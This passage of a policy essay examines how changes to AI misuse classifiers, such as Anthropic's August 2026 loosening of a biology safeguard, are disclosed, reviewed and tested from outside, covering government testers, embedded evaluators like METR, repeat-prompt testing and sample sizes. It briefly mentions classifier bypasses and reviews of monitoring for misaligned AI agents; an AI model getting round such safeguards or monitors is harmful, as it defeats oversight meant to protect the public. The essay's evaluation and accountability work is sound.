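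A job title is enough to show the public how senior the approver was. Readers would reasonably worry more if the head of sales, rather than the head of safety, had approved a looser biology classifier. Publishing the approver's name would add little and could expose them to harassment.

The conditions for reversal should be specific enough that someone could later tell whether they had been met. When a company loosens a threshold, it might commit to restoring the old classifier if the miss rate rises by more than one percentage point or an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak. When it tightens one in an emergency, it should set an expiry date so that the temporary setting doesn't stay in place too long, as Meta's did in 2023.

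### A completed notice for the August loosening

The next table fills in the public part of the notice from Anthropic's August post:

| Field | Entry | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 7, 2026; no classifier version | Partly |
| Models and products | Claude Fable 5, across Anthropic's products | Yes |
| Direction | Looser for biology | Yes |
| Kind of change | New rules on scope, then retraining | Yes |
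| Content newly allowed or blocked | Allowed: more questions about lab results, symptoms and educational biology, and more clinical tasks. Still blocked: virology, toxicology and molecular design | Yes |
| Reason | The launch classifier was deliberately broad and blocked many legitimate users | Yes |
| False positive rate, before and after | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing; no rates before and after | Partly |
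| Miss rate, before and after | | Blank |
| Approver | | Blank |
| Reviewer | Unnamed internal and external experts commented on the changes; no named reviewer of the test results | Partly |
| Conditions for reversal | | Blank |

A reader would need the blank fields filled in to tell whether the change was safe, who was responsible for it and what would make the company reconsider. Disclosing the approver's position and the conditions for reversing the change would hardly help attackers.

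Anthropic may already be able to report part of the miss rate, since it must have used some set of harmful and dual-use requests to check that the new classifier still "generally" triggers. It could publish the size of that set and how many requests each version missed. If it hasn't run the old classifier on the set, it could do so now, provided it kept a copy.

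## Who should review a change and how outsiders can check it

Several kinds of reviewer could check a change like the August loosening, for which Anthropic named neither an approver nor an outside tester:

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk officer or board | Everything | Low | Hours or days | Only what the company allows |
| Government institute | What the company shares, including unreleased safeguards | High, though governments have their own interests | Under three weeks in June 2026 | Yes, within any confidentiality agreement |
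| EU AI Office | Safety reports and records, and more on demand | High | Probably slow | Mostly keeps company reports confidential |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | Disputed | Eleven weeks for one broad assessment | Yes, with redactions |
| Public researcher | The product that customers use | High | Days, but only after release | Yes, within the terms of service |

The two specific times come from real reviews in 2026, and the other entries on speed are rough estimates.

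### Inside the company

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer and the chief executive also approve each Risk Report before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it. The policy doesn't specify whether a new classifier cutoff counts as a relevant decision. But the officer could judge a new cutoff against Anthropic's promise in the policy to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to its safeguards don't significantly increase risk. To keep that promise, someone has to assess the risk before Anthropic deploys a looser classifier.

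Companies can practically review most changes only internally, since a company that retrains several classifiers every two weeks can't send every version to outsiders. But internal reviewers have a conflict of interest, because their employer loses customers when its safeguards block too much. The company can reduce this conflict by having someone outside the team that handles complaints make the decision. It can also require the approver to see results on both harmful and harmless requests before approving a looser threshold.

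Anthropic has some checks on its officer. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic reported every noteworthy change to a safeguard, but not whether loosening one was wise, because the review doesn't cover outcomes.

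Full access also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the safeguards. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors for about eleven months, although its own staff could have checked them at any time.

### Government testers

In June 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards from before and after Anthropic retrained the classifier. This outside check took place within 18 days of the start of the export controls.

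Anthropic gave its own favorable summary of the result in one sentence of its redeployment post, where it wrote that the researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The post doesn't give the number of attacks, the error rates or a comparison of the two versions. The praise covers both versions, so readers can't tell whether the new classifier was better than the one the Amazon researchers had bypassed. The government and Anthropic also had reason to welcome a good result, since the government was lifting its controls and Anthropic was about to put the model back on sale.

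In the same post, Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It also promised early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. The first promise covers the July tightening, but neither covers the August loosening, which was a response to false positives on an existing model. Anthropic could close this gap by promising to share any safeguard against catastrophic misuse that it plans to loosen substantially.

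These promises are voluntary, but the EU AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. Apart from the company's own leaders, it is the only reviewer in the table that could force a company to reverse a loosening. But unless a change triggers an update to the Model Report, the Office might not learn of it until it asks for the company's current description of its safeguards.

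### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

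A Ukrainian news article (Sizov, 2026) describes the agreement's terms in more detail. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

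METR had weaker terms for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. They tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

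That finding comes from a review of misaligned AI systems, not of users seeking help with weapons, so it isn't evidence about Fable 5's biology classifier. But it shows why a reviewer needs the unpublished material. A company's chosen examples of what a classifier blocks could also make the classifier look better than it is, and readers of the public version couldn't tell.

Giving outside reviewers more access doesn't guarantee that the public sees more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

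A committee of the UK Parliament then asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a December 4 letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the report but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence.

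A company and its reviewer could avoid much of the dispute over which figures about a classifier are too sensitive to publish by agreeing on them before the tests. An overall miss rate for each version and the number of requests tested would reveal little to competitors. If they negotiate after seeing the results, the company has more reason to call an unfavorable figure too sensitive.

### How independent embedded evaluators are

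In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties this close would often have to withdraw from an audit.

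The point about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and nothing in the October terms gives METR a comparable legal position. Anthropic announced those terms a month after Gyges wrote, and although it gave up a veto over publication, that doesn't stop it from ending the arrangement.

Anthropic's rules for formal external reviewers cover only some social ties. They exclude anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family, romantic or shared living relationship with anyone who works there. Reviewers' superiors must meet the same conditions. The rules don't exclude employees' friends or people who share an office building with them.

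METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its assessment of research acceleration apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Outsiders still can't know whether METR would have been harsher without its ties to Anthropic.

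Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even perfectly independent evaluators would not be enough. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She therefore wants companies to publish their evidence instead of asking the public to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement.

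Her objection is weaker for safeguard thresholds. A reviewer can spend an afternoon testing a claim like "the new classifier misses no more than 2% of this set of requests" and confirm or refute it. People can still argue about whether the set is a good one, but that is a specific question.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could leave a review of a classifier out of date, because OpenAI might have retrained the classifier again before the results came out.

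### Whether any of these reviews covers recalibration

Under Anthropic's policy on external review, the reviewer receives a Risk Report with almost no redactions, has 30 days to comment publicly, and can criticize both the reasoning and the redactions in the public version. Such a review could help outsiders check a safeguard change, but the policy requires a full review only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions stop an outside reader from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. Neither condition depends on how much Anthropic has changed a safeguard.

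In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic. The Trust could therefore request a review of a loosened biology classifier if the Risk Report discusses it.

Such a review would come late. METR refers to the models in the August report as the "July 15th models," so the report's coverage date was probably July 15, before the August 7 loosening. If Anthropic describes the change in its next report, in February 2027, and a reviewer takes the full 30 days, the public would get an independent opinion in March, seven months after the change.

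METR has mostly worked on other risks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The October agreement is broader and lets METR report on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. That could include classifier changes, but only if METR chose to spend its six people's time on them.

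Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which is better suited to review the biology safeguard because it already has test prompts that models should refuse. Anthropic could ask SecureBio to test every substantial loosening. CAISI's June tests are the closest existing example of this, but they concerned a tightening.

### Which changes need review beforehand

Outside review is most valuable before a company substantially loosens a safeguard against catastrophic misuse. The reviewer should test the old and new versions on the same harmful requests, including some that the company has never seen. The reviewer should also try to disguise harmful requests so that they fit the new exemptions.

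A reviewer with a prepared set of requests and a working connection to both classifiers could probably finish in a week or two, so the company should make these arrangements before it needs them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of research acceleration took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, but METR was studying a much broader question. A wait of eleven weeks would have kept biologists from using the August classifier until late October.

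Soon after a company tightens a safeguard in an emergency, the reviewer should check that the fix works against variations of the bypass and measure how many harmless requests it blocks. Reviewing the fix before deployment would leave the bypass open for longer, unless the model is offline, as Fable 5 was in June.

Small changes that loosen a safeguard need only internal approval until their combined effect passes a set limit. An outside reviewer can then test the current version against the last one it examined. The reviewer should also check a few randomly chosen minor changes each quarter, because a company could otherwise avoid review by labelling a large change as small. For safeguards against common and less severe misuse, such as simple scams, review after release is usually enough.

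### Sending the same prompts again

Anyone can check whether a product's behavior has changed by sending a fixed set of prompts, recording which ones the safeguard blocks, and repeating the test later. This doesn't require the company's permission. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests important alongside access.

Researchers have used the same approach to study whole models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 became stricter, directly answering 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5 became less strict, rising from 2% to 8%. The change in GPT-4 is too large to attribute to chance, while the change in GPT-3.5 is borderline.

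Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked for unannounced changes. They compared answers from 31 commercial services running four of Meta's openly available Llama models with answers from Meta's original files, and found detectable differences in 11 of the 31. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their method had a median 77% chance of catching the kinds of alteration they tested. Abraham and Bucknall cite both studies, along with newer techniques that aim to detect silent updates efficiently.

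These methods need adapting for safeguard classifiers. Gao and colleagues had an original to compare with, but nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Fable 5's classifiers, so a tester must rely on responses recorded earlier. The choice of prompts also matters more, and the tester needs prompts close to the classifiers' boundary in each subject where it might move.

A refusal can also come from the main model's training instead of the classifier. Fable 5 displays fallback notices, which a tester can count separately from ordinary refusals. The tester should send the whole set of prompts twice on the first day to measure random variation. Classifiers that score the model's answers may give different results for the same prompt, because the model words its answer differently each time.

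Testers also have to use the same product every time. Abraham and Bucknall found seven companies with both a chatbot and a programming interface, and none disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was running. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, applies its own content filter to OpenAI models by default, so someone testing through Azure could mistake a change by Microsoft for one by OpenAI.

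### How many prompts a test needs

In the worked example of an invented company that loosened its classifier, false positives fell from 5% to 0.75% and misses rose from 1% to 3%. The number of prompts an outsider would need to detect each change is approximately

- *n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after, and *n* is the number of prompts for each version. The constant 7.85 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The first row of the table uses this formula, and the other rows vary the test.

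| Test | False positives fall from 5% to 0.75% | Misses rise from 1% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | about 240 harmless prompts | about 770 harmful prompts |
| More cautious formula for small counts | about 290 | about 870 |
| Same prompts both times, with every changed verdict in one direction | about 190 | about 400 |
| Basic formula with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm | about 520 | about 1,660 |

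With 240 harmless prompts, the tester would expect about 12 blocks before the change and 2 after. With 770 harmful prompts, about 8 would get through before the change and 23 after. The basic formula somewhat underestimates the number of prompts needed when counts are this low, so a careful tester would use the larger numbers in the second row.

Reusing the same prompts makes the test more sensitive, because differences between prompts no longer add noise. The third row shows the best case, where the company has only moved a cutoff, so every changed verdict goes the same way. After retraining, some verdicts will change in each direction, so the tester will need more prompts.

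The last row is for people who test regularly. Someone who tests every week at 5% significance should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the company changes nothing. At 0.1%, they would expect one about every twenty years, but they would need more than twice as many prompts.

A large change in one subject is much easier to detect. In June, Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 high school biology questions that seconds0 sent. If someone had repeated the test after the August change and found 10 still blocked, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. Fifteen questions would be enough to show that the safeguards had probably become less strict on school biology, but not how often they block real biology students.

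Misses are harder for outsiders to measure, partly because the test is larger. Also, few people have hundreds of realistic requests for help with a biological weapon, and those who do have good reason not to share them. Sending them could get a tester's account banned, and any that got through might produce dangerous answers. Even SecureBio's BioTIER set has only 249 prompts that models should refuse no matter who asks. With that many prompts, a tester would have roughly a one in three chance of detecting a rise in misses from 1% to 3%.

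Outside researchers can still get a hint about how many harmful requests a safeguard misses by testing harmless prompts near its blocking threshold. If the safeguard stops blocking many of these prompts, it may have become more accurate, or it may be letting more harmful requests through. Researchers then have a reason to ask the company for its miss rate.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Even harmless tests can conflict with a company's terms of service. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, forbids using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and these restrictions could plausibly cover some tests.

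Companies do enforce such terms. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university researcher the same way. But a researcher who depends on Claude for other work might not want to risk losing access.

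Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor, a rule that would protect people who test AI systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall note that copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law already contain comparable protections.

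If people testing safeguards had to notify the company in advance, the company could recognize their accounts and treat them differently, so notice should come after the test. A ban on testing for commercial purposes could exclude businesses such as Artificial Analysis, whose tests provided some of the best public evidence on Fable 5's fallbacks. It would be better to require testers to publish their results and to bar them from using the results to build a competing model.

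A safe harbor for benchmarking shouldn't let anyone send requests for help with weapons, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher. For those tests, a company can give vetted reviewers a separate connection that returns the classifier's verdict but not the model's answer. The reviewers could then run hundreds of dangerous prompts through the old and new versions on the same day without obtaining dangerous information. They would still need to test the complete product occasionally, because a classifier that works on the test connection may be switched off elsewhere.
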